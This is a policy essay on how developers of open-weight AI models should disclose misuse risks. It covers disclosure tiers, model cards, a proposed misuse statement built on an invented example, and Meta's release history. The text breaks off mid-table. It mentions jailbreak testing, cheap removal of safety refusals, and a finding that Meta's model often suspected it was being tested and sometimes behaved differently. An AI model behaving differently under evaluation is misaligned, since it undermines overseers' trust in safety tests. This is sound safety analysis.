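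The case also complicates the charge that such warnings are marketing, because this one brought the company useful attention and still seems to have been sincere. Ekins's slides record invitations from governments and universities, a phone call from the FBI, and approaches from companies with business ideas. Ekins later asked whether the work should have been published, and whether researchers should do such work at all.

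### What to publish, share and keep back

Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing hazardous information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors compared with good ones. For an AI company, this suggests publishing findings about misuse by default, sharing the details with people who need them to check the findings or fix a problem, and withholding material that would mainly save an attacker work.

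| Who receives it | What belongs there | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | What kinds of harm the model could assist, how the company tested this, the overall results and their uncertainty, and the reasons for release | People can prepare and can challenge the decision, while attackers learn little about method |
| Independent evaluators | Test questions, full answers and scoring records | They cannot verify the results without them |
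| Affected defenders | The particular weakness, before publication where possible | They can repair it or add protection |
| Governments | Specific threats that they can counter, for example by controlling materials | They can act where companies cannot |
| Nobody outside the team that needs it | Working attack methods, harmful outputs, and models trained for harm | Defenders gain little, and a leak could do great damage |

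A company could make an exception for anything in the last row, but the person asking should have to show what defence it would make possible. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss the legal scholar Peter Swire's observation that armies do not publish the location of their minefields because outsiders have little to teach them about it. The same reasoning applies to a file of harmful answers, but not to a testing method, which outsiders can often improve.

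A harmless-looking detail can also belong in a restricted row. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest missing piece carries the most risk. That piece may be a practical technique with many legitimate uses, so a company that removes only the frightening words from its report may leave in the part an attacker needs. When a company is unsure, Lewis and colleagues usually favor caution, because underestimating a hazard tends to have worse consequences than overestimating it.

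The company should not make these choices entirely by itself. Under its policy *Dual Use Research of Concern*, the academic publisher Springer can order a special review of a manuscript's misuse risk and decline to publish if the risk outweighs the benefit. A company that posts a report on its own website has no editor to do this. It could ask outside specialists to review the risk instead, and it should do so before running a dangerous test, when it can still decide not to create the information.

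### Comparison with the MLCommons criteria

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, faced a similar choice about what to release when it tested how well models resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Across eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for ordinary harmful requests to 18.65% with jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues say that such decisions should consider how severe a weakness is, whether it works on other systems, how easily it scales, whether someone can fix it, and its possible consequences.

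The table applies these criteria to three findings, with severity and consequences combined.

| Criterion | A jailbreak of one hosted model | A jailbreak of many open-weight models | The drug-design finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and consequences | Depend on what the model can do | Depend on what the models can do | Potentially very severe, but unproven |
| Transferability | May be low | High | High, since similar software was public |
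| Scalability | Limited once the owner notices | High, with nobody watching | High on a computer, low in a laboratory |
| Patchability | The owner can fix it | Nobody can fix existing copies | Nobody can fix everyone's software |
| Suggested disclosure | Details to the owner, and publication after the fix | The kind of weakness to everyone, prompts only to reviewers | The warning to everyone, but no molecules or detailed method |

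MLCommons' decisions mostly match this division. It published an overall grade for each model, how much each model's safety changed under attack, and combined results for all eight models by type of harm. It withheld the attack prompts and code but lets authorised auditors and researchers examine them. Withholding them also keeps developers from training their models to pass the test.

MLCommons did not publish how each model performed on each type of harm, because it had only 24 starting prompts per type and its automated judge still made too many errors. One of its members had suggested that anyone publishing such sensitive results has an obligation to be accurate. That condition is sensible, since a false accusation can ruin a safe product, and wrongly reassuring people about an unsafe one can do more harm. But companies should not use it as an excuse to stay silent permanently, because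 they can publish an imprecise result and say that it is imprecise, or say that they don't know.

MLCommons also expects never to publish individual models' results on weapons capable of mass casualties, because they would help attackers choose a model. But it plans to publish individual results on child sexual exploitation once it can state their margins of error, because child-safety experts said the results would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse. How much to disclose therefore depends on more than the severity of the harm.

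A developer can't follow the MLCommons practice on weapons exactly, because results pooled across eight models are almost no help in judging whether one company was right to release one of them. OpenAI published the biology scores of its maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss next to those of named competitors, and without those scores nobody could have questioned its decision. Publishing them may have helped a few attackers choose a model. That risk is worth taking when the scores are similar, as they were. When the new model is far ahead, the risk is a better reason to withhold the weights than to withhold the scores.

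### Weaknesses that nobody can patch centrally

Weaknesses in published weights are the hardest to disclose. When a researcher finds a flaw in a hosted model, everyone who knows about it can keep it secret until the owner fixes it. There is no date by which every downloaded copy will be fixed, so the flaw would have to stay secret for as long as anyone might use one. The developer also doesn't know who has the model, so it can only warn them publicly.

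Waiting to disclose a weakness is also risky, because anyone with the weights can look for it unobserved. Since publication can't be undone, Maple and colleagues judged each decision to disclose by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm.

What a developer should say about a weakness depends on who can still protect against it. Suppose the developer learns that a simple trick defeats the model's refusals. Disclosing this would help businesses that offer the model to customers, because they could add their own filters, and it would add little for attackers who have the weights, since they can already remove the refusals with further training. The developer should describe the kind of trick publicly and soon, recommend a protection, and share the exact prompts only with evaluators.

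A newly discovered dangerous ability is much worse. Suppose the developer finds, a year after release, that the model gives far more help with a biological weapon than its tests had indicated. No business can filter this ability out of copies on other people's computers. The developer should give the details to governments, which may be able to control the materials an attacker would need. It should also publicly withdraw its assurance, in general terms, even though this will draw some attention to the model, because other companies may be using that assurance to argue that their own releases add little risk.

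A company that discovers a weakness in a model before release has better options than it would afterward. It can retrain the model, offer it only through a hosted service, or withhold it. A company that plans to publish weights should therefore search most thoroughly for weaknesses while it still has the only copy.

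## What a misuse statement should contain

Developers of open-weight models usually put misuse warnings in the model card, a short document on the page where people download the model. Most cards contain little information about misuse that a reader could check, partly because the format was created for a different purpose.

### Model cards, impact statements and publication norms

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, then at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted the cards to help people choosing a model compare ethics and fairness as well as performance, and to give people affected by a model enough information to seek a remedy. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), their proposal had nine sections and two worked examples, a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. The section on ethical considerations covers risks,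 harms and mitigations. That suits a smile detector, which mostly does harm by working badly, for example on some groups of people, but a dual-use model can also do harm when it works as intended.

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that most of the heavily downloaded models had one, though some cards were much more informative than others. When the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, weekly downloads tended to rise. Developers therefore have some commercial reason to write a card, but not to include unfavorable information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) sampled 100 cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture, performance measures and computing needs, while only about 60% mentioned uses the model was not meant for.

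In 2020 the machine learning conference NeurIPS required every paper to discuss its possible effects on society, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed all 1,898 resulting statements. The average statement was 169 words long, and 10% of authors effectively opted out. In a survey they cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statements. The longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse in detail.

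*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined 300 statements more closely and found several kinds that were uninformative. Some authors wrote only that a malicious actor could misuse the technology. Others praised their work at length and added one sentence of caution at the end. One team argued that its method was unlikely to help misusers because it merely improved on existing ones, but gave no baseline or measurement to support this claim about marginal risk.

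NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist the following year. Ashurst and colleagues attribute the weak statements partly to unclear guidance and partly to incentives, since the conference required a statement but set no standard for its quality. The experiment is therefore better evidence about vague requirements than about misuse statements in general. Many of the authors were also theorists with no product to release, whereas a company publishing a finished model has much more to report.

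Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) drew on this experience and on the release of GPT-2. The organisation, which brings together companies, researchers and other groups, made six recommendations:

1. Researchers should report more in their papers, including their motivation, the possible consequences and the computing power they used.
2. They should make it normal to discuss consequences with colleagues.
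3. Research leaders should review consequences early, while a project can still change.
4. They should commend people who identify harms, so that nobody fears being punished for it.
5. Conferences and journals should assess how well authors have considered the consequences.
6. They should decide separately whether a paper is too risky to publish.

To avoid boilerplate, the white paper recommends that researchers write about what their own work adds, cite others for the general dangers, and write more when the advance is larger. It also recommends that they report computing power, partly because the figure gives readers an idea of who else could build something similar.

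### The case against ordinary model cards

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that open-weight models need more than an ordinary model card. They examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% of the models had some safety-specific content. How well a model was documented depended on who had made it, not on how popular it was.

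Even these figures may overstate how well the cards cover misuse. The researchers searched for keywords to see which dangers the cards covered, and 256 models matched the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the keywords for that category include any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions "coding capabilities" would count. A match also doesn't show that anyone tested the model.

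The researchers' more important complaint is that many safety sections warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the developer tested it, how it failed, or what kind of pressure made it fail. Many cards also omit whether the model was trained on another model's answers. If it was, it may have picked up that model's refusal habits and blind spots.

Chae and colleagues propose three layers of documents:

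- A safety card tells people what the model does and where it came from.
- An acceptable use policy tells them what they should not do with it. Only 21.2% of the models had one.
- A licence makes those limits legally binding.

The layers often conflict. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards don't mention it, and the models' standard open-source licences grant broad rights without its limits. The researchers suggest attaching the policy to a revised licence, which would help honest businesses understand their obligations. The safety card is the most useful layer for deliberate misuse because it can help people other than the misuser.

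Their template for the card is much more concrete than the usual disclaimer. In it, the developer reports how the model responded to direct requests, disguised requests, role-play and gradual escalation, and how much effort it took to get past the safeguards. The developer also lists what it did not test, a contact for safety concerns, and the date of the next review.

As a misuse statement, though, the card has gaps. It makes safety benchmarks optional because the researchers consider a model's origins more important. That priority suits a business trying to understand why a model refuses certain requests, but someone judging whether the release was dangerous needs to know what the model can do. The card also has no field for likely attackers or the reasons for release. It does have a field for the most effective way around the safeguards, which a public version should describe only in general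 terms.

### Ten fields and the reason for each

An adequate statement would keep the best parts of the safety card and add what a reader needs to judge the release.

1. Who might misuse the model, and for what. A test result means little unless readers know whose abilities the test was meant to represent. If the company describes these people before testing starts, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recommends, it can't choose, after seeing the results, the attacker who makes them look best.

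2. Which version the company tested, when, and who did the testing. A late change in training can make earlier results obsolete. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after any material change to the training data, later training, design, tools or form of release. Readers also need to know whether outside testers had the weights, who paid them, and whether the company could stop them from publishing.

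3. Results against a stated baseline. One comparison should be with the best model people can already download, and another with tools that don't use AI. Without both, a company can choose whichever makes the added danger look smaller.

4. Results after someone removes the safeguards. Tse and colleagues consider this kind of test a necessary step before an open-weight release. The statement should include what the removal cost, because the cost shows who could afford it.

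5. What the company did not test. Otherwise readers may mistake a missing result for a good one. Common gaps include other languages, long tasks and use with other software. For models that reason at length before answering, Tse and colleagues also want developers to disclose whether their safety monitoring covers the reasoning or only the final answer.

6. What the company withheld, why, and who can see it. An unexplained gap could be caution or, as Partnership on AI warns, a way of protecting intellectual property.

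7. Why the company released the model in this form. The explanation should cover the expected benefits, the company's commercial interest, and why a hosted service or a staged release would not have been enough. A reader can't weigh the risks without knowing what they were supposed to buy.

8. What would change the company's judgement. A limit set in advance is harder to explain away later. Partnership on AI suggests that researchers imagine regretting publication a year later and ask what went wrong. Even after release, the company can withdraw its reassurance and hold back the next model.

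9. Where to report abuse, and what happens to a report. With downloaded copies, the developer depends on others to tell it about abuse.

10. When the company will update the statement. Readers need to know how long they can rely on the results as attackers' tools improve.

The framework by Tse and colleagues supports most of these fields, but its purpose is to help developers decide whether to release a model. It sorts models into three zones: green for full release with documentation and monitoring, yellow for restricted or staged release, and red for suspension. It recommends detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data, but it doesn't specify what a public misuse statement must contain.

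The two approaches also differ over how to set limits. Tse and colleagues want an overall judgement that combines the conditions in which people will use the model, the likely attackers, the model's abilities, and how much harm society can absorb. This is a sensible way to decide, since no single score captures all four. But outsiders can't easily check an overall judgement, and a company under pressure to release can adjust it without anyone noticing. The public statement should therefore include at least one measurable limit and the defences the company relies on.

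### The same facts, written twice

Suppose an imaginary company, Larch, publishes the weights of a model called Heron. A statement of the usual kind might read:

> Larch takes safety seriously. Internal and external experts tested Heron extensively, and it declined most harmful requests. Testing showed no significant increase in risk over comparable models. Like any language model, Heron may produce harmful content, and malicious actors could misuse it. Larch is releasing Heron to bring the benefits of AI to more communities and encourages everyone to use it responsibly.

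Here is what Larch could have written instead. All names and figures are invented.

| Field | Statement |
|---|---|
| Likely misusers | A criminal with a computer science degree, $10,000 and one month, who attacks small firms' networks. A professional team that removes Heron's refusals and publishes the result. Larch wrote these descriptions on 2 November, before testing. |
| Version and testers | Heron 1.0, the same file that people download; its hash is on the download page. Larch's staff tested it from 4 to 22 January. Alder, an outside firm paid by Larch, repeated the tests with the full weights and could publish without Larch's approval. |
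| Baseline | Each of 200 tasks requires a working attack on a practice system, with ten attempts allowed. Attack tools without AI solved 22 tasks (11%). Wren 3, the best open-weight model available on 4 January, solved 54 (27%) after Larch removed its refusals. |
| With and without safeguards | Heron solved 12 tasks (6%) as released, because it refused most of them. It solved 68 (34%) after further training that took one day and cost $400. |
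| Not tested | Languages other than English, attacks lasting more than a day, and Heron working with a stronger hosted model. In biology, Larch used only multiple-choice questions. |
| Withheld | The tasks, which attackers could use for practice, and the modified model. Independent evaluators can apply to see the tasks. |
| Reason for release | Heron works in 14 languages that other open-weight models handle badly, and clinics can run it without sending patient records elsewhere, which a hosted service would require. Larch also sells technical support for it. |
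| What would change the judgement | If anyone gets a modified Heron to solve 80 tasks (40%), Larch will withdraw this assessment and postpone its next open-weight release. |
| Reporting abuse | Through the form on the download page. Larch replies within three working days. |
| Next update | 1 July, after Larch repeats the modification test with newer tools, or within 14 days of a confirmed serious case. |

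The vague version isn't false. Heron did decline most harmful requests, and its lead over Wren 3 was not statistically significant. The lead was 7 percentage points, and if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points:

1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 200 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 200) ≈ 0.09

The true difference could therefore be anywhere from 2 points in Wren 3's favour to 16 points in Heron's. Both models attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would probably narrow the range. A reader told only that there was "no significant increase in risk" would not learn that the increase could be large, that Heron, once modified, solved three times as many tasks as tools without AI, or that the modification cost $400.

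A reader of the detailed version could still approve of the release, since Wren 3 already gives attackers most of this ability and the languages may matter a great deal. But a reader who disagrees can dispute specific claims. Another laboratory could repeat the modification, apply for the tasks, or show that Larch had handicapped Wren 3.

Outsiders still couldn't tell whether Larch had run other tests and left out the bad ones. Partnership on AI suggests that researchers who delay a paper publish its hash, so they can later prove when they wrote it. Larch could publish a hash of its test plan in November, then release the plan itself with the model. Anyone could then compare the tests Larch planned with those it reported.

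### What a developer can report after release

Six months later, Larch might want to announce that it knows of no serious misuse. Like OpenAI's similar announcement about GPT-2, that would be weak evidence unless Larch also explained where it had looked.

The company has some indirect evidence. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of comparable hosted models, checking modified versions that people share publicly, and exchanging warnings with other organisations. If Larch also offers Heron as a hosted service, it can describe what its customers tried to do. But someone planning a serious crime has good reason to use a private copy, so Larch may learn from the hosted service what kinds of abuse occur, but not how common they are elsewhere.

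Counts are also easy to misread. If Larch receives 40 reports and confirms six, there have been at least six cases. Larch can't turn that into a rate, because one download may serve thousands of people and one person may download the file many times. A rise in reports could mean more abuse or that more people have found the reporting form.

Larch could build a hidden signal, or watermark, into the text Heron generates. A watermark can help trace text to Heron, but users can remove it with some effort, so its absence is poor evidence that a criminal didn't use Heron.

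Hosting platforms can see more than the developer in some respects, such as which modified versions people upload and how often others download them. Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms ask users to acknowledge the safety information before downloading, collect reports of misuse, and remove models repeatedly linked to it. But neither platforms nor developers can see what people do with a model on a private computer.

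Safety information also tends to get lost when people modify a model and upload it again. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that the original restrictions on use don't reliably carry over to these versions. Chae and colleagues propose digitally signed, machine-readable cards that would let a platform automatically show which model a new one came from. The original test results should not be presented as if they applied to the new version, because even a little further training can change how a model behaves. Whoever modified the model needs to test it again.

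Outside researchers can check things that neither the developer nor the platform has a reason to publicize. They can repeat Larch's tests on the published file, try cheaper ways of removing the model's refusals, and test a sample of the modified versions to see how many still refuse anything. Larch's statement should link to their results, including any that contradict it.

### What small developers can afford

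Filling in ten fields could be a heavy burden for a start-up or a university group. Partnership on AI worries that extensive reviews would put smaller organisations at a disadvantage if they became standard. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often cost a lot and inform few people, but reply that the readers of model cards are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. This reply is only partly convincing, since many people who download models are hobbyists, but it is a good reason to keep the public statement short and put the details in a separate report.

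The work required for a misuse statement should depend on what the model can do. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures for models well below the best closed ones, and Partnership on AI would let researchers reporting small advances cite a fuller discussion elsewhere. Requirements for misuse statements could have three levels, based on how the model performs in dangerous areas after someone removes its safeguards.

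| Ability in dangerous areas | What the developer publishes | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| Well below models that people can already download | One page that answers all ten questions briefly and cites an existing assessment of a stronger model | The developer, using public benchmarks |
| About level with the best downloadable models | All ten fields, with its own results before and after removing safeguards | The developer, with an outside check of the main results |
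| Above anything people can download | All ten fields in detail, several kinds of attacker, and an account of what defenders received before release | The developer and independent testers who have the full weights |

Even the lowest level requires some testing, because a developer has to show that its model belongs there. The testing can be modest, since removing a small model's refusals takes few resources and low scores on a public knowledge benchmark are still fairly reassuring. A team that adapts an existing model could report what it changed and retest the abilities and refusals that might be affected.

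The levels should not depend on the size of the company or on computing power alone. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous in biology than a much larger general model. Partnership on AI also notes that a modest improvement can be enough for a harmful technology to become widely used. A small company whose model reaches the highest level should therefore meet the full standard. If it can't pay for the tests, it can offer the model through a hosted service until someone else pays for them.

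## Meta's record: what it released and what it said about abuse

Meta has the resources to publish the fullest kind of misuse statement, and it has released models for longer than most of its rivals. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a safety policy from April 2026, mentions more than a decade of open-source releases. In that time the company went from releasing programs that label objects in photographs to releasing a version of a model that, by its own assessment, might help people make chemical or biological weapons. It also started disclosing far more about misuse. But the long safety reports it published in the spring and summer of 2026 covered closed models, and in October it released the weights of its strongest open model before the full report was ready.

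### From research code to the LLaMA leak

Facebook's AI laboratory, FAIR, regularly published its code and trained models in the 2010s. In 2018 it released Detectron, which finds and labels objects in images, and DensePose, which maps the pixels of a photographed person onto a model of the human body. These tools could be used for animation and robotics, but also to monitor crowds. Researchers normally published such work as a paper with a code repository, and few people expected either to discuss abuse. OpenAI announced GPT-2 a year later, and NeurIPS did not ask authors about harmful effects until 2020, so Facebook was probably no worse than the rest of its field.

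By May 2022 Facebook had renamed itself Meta, and expectations had changed. *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) presented a family of models, the largest of which, OPT-175B, was about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. Anyone could download most of the smaller versions, but researchers had to apply for the largest and could not use it commercially. Meta's team cited Partnership on AI's recommendations as a reason for publishing its code and training logbook. It reported that OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 did, and it considered the technology premature for commercial use. The team was frank about these problems, but it tested for offensive and biased output and did not measure how much the model would help a fraudster or a propagandist.

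In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers and textbooks. It published the weights and put a demonstration online, and users soon found that the model wrote authoritative-sounding nonsense. Meta closed the demonstration after three days. The weights stayed available, but Meta could no longer observe how people used the model.

Meta released the first LLaMA model in February 2023 to approved researchers only, and the weights leaked within about a week. That June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected the weights to spread, and asked how it had assessed the risks before the release. As an example of the danger, they noted that LLaMA wrote a message in which the sender poses as somebody's son and begs for money, a request ChatGPT refused.

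The example is weak, because a swindler hardly needs a language model to write such a message. It also compares a finished product with a model that Meta had not trained to refuse anything. The senators' question about risk assessment was much better. Meta had tested LLaMA for bias, toxicity and false statements, but its plan for limiting misuse depended on thousands of strangers not sharing the model file.

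Inside Meta, the leak strengthened the case for openness. According to Fortune (2024), LLaMA caught on with developers after it leaked, and two of Meta's research leaders, Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, wanted to release its successor widely. They expected openness to improve the model faster and at lower cost. These are good business reasons, but they have nothing to do with whether the release was safe.

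Meta did, however, withhold a model when the abuse was easy to picture. In June 2023 it announced Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from a two-second recording, but did not release the model or code, citing the risk of misuse. It published a paper and described a classifier for recognising Voicebox's output.

### Llama 2 to Llama 4

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 to anyone who accepted its licence. In *Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported that more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, had tried to make the model misbehave. They also tested whether it could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. They called those findings marginal but gave no scores, so outsiders could not check them.

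Meta published the chat version together with a base version that had no trained refusals. The chat version's refusals could also be removed. That October, Gade, Lermen and colleagues described in *BadLlama* how they had done so with the 13-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

The evidence improved with Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes two uplift studies. In one, 62 Meta volunteers, both experts and novices, attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet and then a similar one with the model as well. In the other, pairs of people spent up to six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with only the internet and others with the model as well. Specialists then scored the plans. Neither study found a significant benefit from the model.

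These designs were sensible because they tested people as well as knowledge and compared the model with a search engine. In the hacking study, practice on the first challenge could have inflated scores on the second, which makes the lack of a significant improvement somewhat more reassuring. But 62 people are too few to rule out a modest effect, as the much larger laboratory trial of 2026 also shows. The studies also provide little evidence about what a team could do after retraining the weights for the purpose.

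Meta argued for open weights in its 2024 submission to NTIA, and Zuckerberg defended them publicly that July in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models are safer against accidental harm because more people can examine them. On deliberate misuse, he wrote that these models learn from information already on the internet, so one should ask whether they enable more harm than a quick web search would. This was a fair argument for Llama 3.1, since Meta had run roughly that comparison. Comparing a model with web search is also a more demanding standard than the one Meta later used, because a search engine does not get more dangerous when a competitor publishes a stronger model.

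Zuckerberg said on a 2024 podcast, quoted by Dataconomy, that Meta would stop releasing models openly if a qualitative change in their abilities made doing so irresponsible. In February 2025 the company turned this into a policy, the Frontier AI Framework, which sorts models into moderate, high and critical risk. Meta called it a first version and expected to update it. A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, found the threshold for cyberattacks very high and the suggested safeguards unpromising. Those safeguards included further training, misuse filters, checks against sanctions lists, blocking by location, and staged release. The critic concluded that Meta would probably not publish the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, and would at most offer access through an API.

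That was a natural reading, because filters and location checks require a server that Meta controls. But the policy did not immediately lead to better disclosure. In the model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta described expert-designed tests on chemical and biological weapons but gave no scores. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025).

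### Muse Spark stays closed

Meta spent the following months rebuilding its AI work under Alexandr Wang, and in April 2026 it put a new model, Muse Spark, into its Meta AI assistant without publishing the weights. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post of 8 April, Meta announced version 2 of its safety policy, now called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. It also promised reports on what it had tested, what it had found and where its evaluations fell short. The same standards would apply to open, API and closed releases.

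Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, is more than 150 pages long and contains far more about misuse than anything Meta had published for a Llama model. It compares Muse Spark with named models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and includes results unfavourable to Meta. An automated attacker that adapted over several turns got forbidden answers from Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that statements suspecting a test appeared more often in Muse Spark's output than in that of any other model it had examined. Meta then checked whether this suspicion affected the model's behaviour and found effects in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous abilities.

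The main finding was that, before safeguards, Muse Spark did well enough on chemical and biological weapons that Meta could not rule out a material contribution to the attacks its policy describes. Meta therefore rated the risk "high". With safeguards in place, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and launched the model.

The lower rating is for Muse Spark inside Meta AI. The safeguards behind it work very differently on a downloaded copy.

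| Safeguard | On Meta's servers | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | Users cannot retrain the model | Users can train the refusals away |
| Detecting and deterring persistent malicious users | Meta can see requests and act on them | Meta sees nothing |
| Monitoring possible attackers over a long period | Meta can link requests over time | Meta sees nothing |
| Fixing jailbreaks that testers find | Meta fixed most of those found by an outside team before launch | Meta can fix only later versions |

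Even the refusal scores depend partly on Meta's servers. Muse Spark scored 98% on one set of hazardous biology requests, compared with 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta ran this test on the whole deployed system, so the score does not measure how often the model alone would refuse.

Cybersecurity risk was less worrying in April. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of a set of hacking puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark also completed none of ten more realistic scenarios. Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower", mainly because of the model's limited capabilities, and cited its misuse monitoring as an additional control.

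Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), published in June, covers a closed variant and again gives the model's refusals as a reason for releasing it within Meta AI. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, the company could no longer rule out "high" risk in cybersecurity either. It again concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level, so it was now relying on safeguards for two of the three dangers in its policy.

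In May, Wang spoke about the model at length for the first time, on the Core Memory podcast episode *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026). He argued that Meta could catch up with its rivals. Given the ratings, keeping the weights closed was the cautious course, but in October Meta published the weights of a newer version.

### What the Muse Glimmer card measured

On 10 August, Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters. It learned partly from Muse Spark's outputs, a method called distillation. Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF* package contains compressed versions of the model that fit on a single good graphics card. People downloaded that package alone 136,783 times in one month.

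The card states that Glimmer is not "Frontier AI" under Meta's policy because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The policy therefore did not require a full risk assessment, but Meta, to its credit, did one anyway "as a matter of prudence". It rated the risk "moderate or lower" in all three areas but measured it in only one.

Meta assessed Glimmer on chemical and biological weapons using six public benchmarks and its own tests of the practical obstacles that stop real attackers. It inferred the ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control, reasoning that Glimmer is broadly weaker than the first Muse Spark, which had received the same rating in both.

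The inference is plausible, since a model about as capable as its small competitors is unlikely to be an exceptional hacker. But "broadly weaker" describes an average, and a model built for coding and long tasks that use software tools could be relatively strong at attacking software. Testing it on a few hacking puzzles would have settled the matter with little effort. Muse Spark's own rating also counted Meta's monitoring as an extra control, which is absent when someone runs a copy of Glimmer on a private computer.

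The table gives the card's biology and chemistry scores as percentages. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 are open-weight models of similar size from Google and Alibaba, and Kimi K3 is a much larger one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The last column gives Muse Spark's scores from the April report.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
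| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice (WMDP) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice (WMDP) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 87.3 |

Meta concluded that Glimmer was roughly in line with models of its size and weaker than larger open ones, and therefore unlikely to enable new threats. The scores mostly support this. Gemma, which people could already download, beats Glimmer on four of the six tests. The exception is the test of laboratory procedures, which involves spotting what is wrong with an experiment. Glimmer, which runs on a home computer, leads Gemma on that test by more than four points and comes within two of Kimi K3, one of the largest open models. This result doesn't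 overturn Meta's conclusion, but the card should have mentioned it.

This is a marginal-risk argument that compares Meta's model with other companies' open models, whereas Zuckerberg's 2024 essay used a search engine as the baseline. The new baseline rises with each release.

The card doesn't mention a version trained for harm, or any test of the model with its refusals removed. If Meta ran the knowledge tests before adding safeguards, which its policy describes as typical, they give some idea of what an unrestricted Glimmer knows, but not of what further training could add. The safety rows in the card's general benchmark table test whether the model leaks private information and whether a hostile document can hijack it. Those are risks to the person using Glimmer, and the tests don't measure what that person could do to others.

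Meta admitted that its testing "has not, and could not, cover all scenarios" and advised developers to add their own protections. Its limits on use are weak. Meta lists as out of scope illegal uses and anything the Apache 2.0 licence prohibits, but this standard open-source licence has no list of forbidden applications.

The model card is a decent disclosure for a model of this size. It shows the competitors, the scores, and which ratings Meta inferred. Meta could have improved it most by including an inexpensive attempt to retrain the model for harm, because many people can afford to retrain a model that fits on one graphics card.

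### How Muse Spark became downloadable

eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that, with Glimmer, Meta announced it would publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark within weeks. The announcement left Meta free to choose the version and the date. It also made the release harder to cancel, since dropping a plan after announcing it invites questions.

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2 and describes software for training it further, both on examples and by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Meta encouraged developers to customise the model this way. Honest users need to be able to do so, but attackers can use the same methods to remove refusals. With 816 billion parameters, Muse Spark Open is far more expensive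 to retrain than Glimmer, so most individuals can't do it themselves, but they can download someone else's version. The software company Unsloth already hosts a converted copy, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

Meta's announcement has three short paragraphs on safety. The company acknowledged that open weights carry their own risks and said it had given the model extra safety training for that reason. It reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and said the model had met the thresholds for release. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon".

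The announcement doesn't explain how a rating that had depended on safeguards could apply to a file that anyone can change. Meta could not rule out "high" risk in two areas for version 1.1, and version 1.2 is presumably at least as capable unless Meta deliberately weakened it. The company could justify an acceptable rating in four ways, each of which requires different evidence.

| Possible justification | Evidence it requires | What Meta wrote in the announcement |
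|---|---|---|
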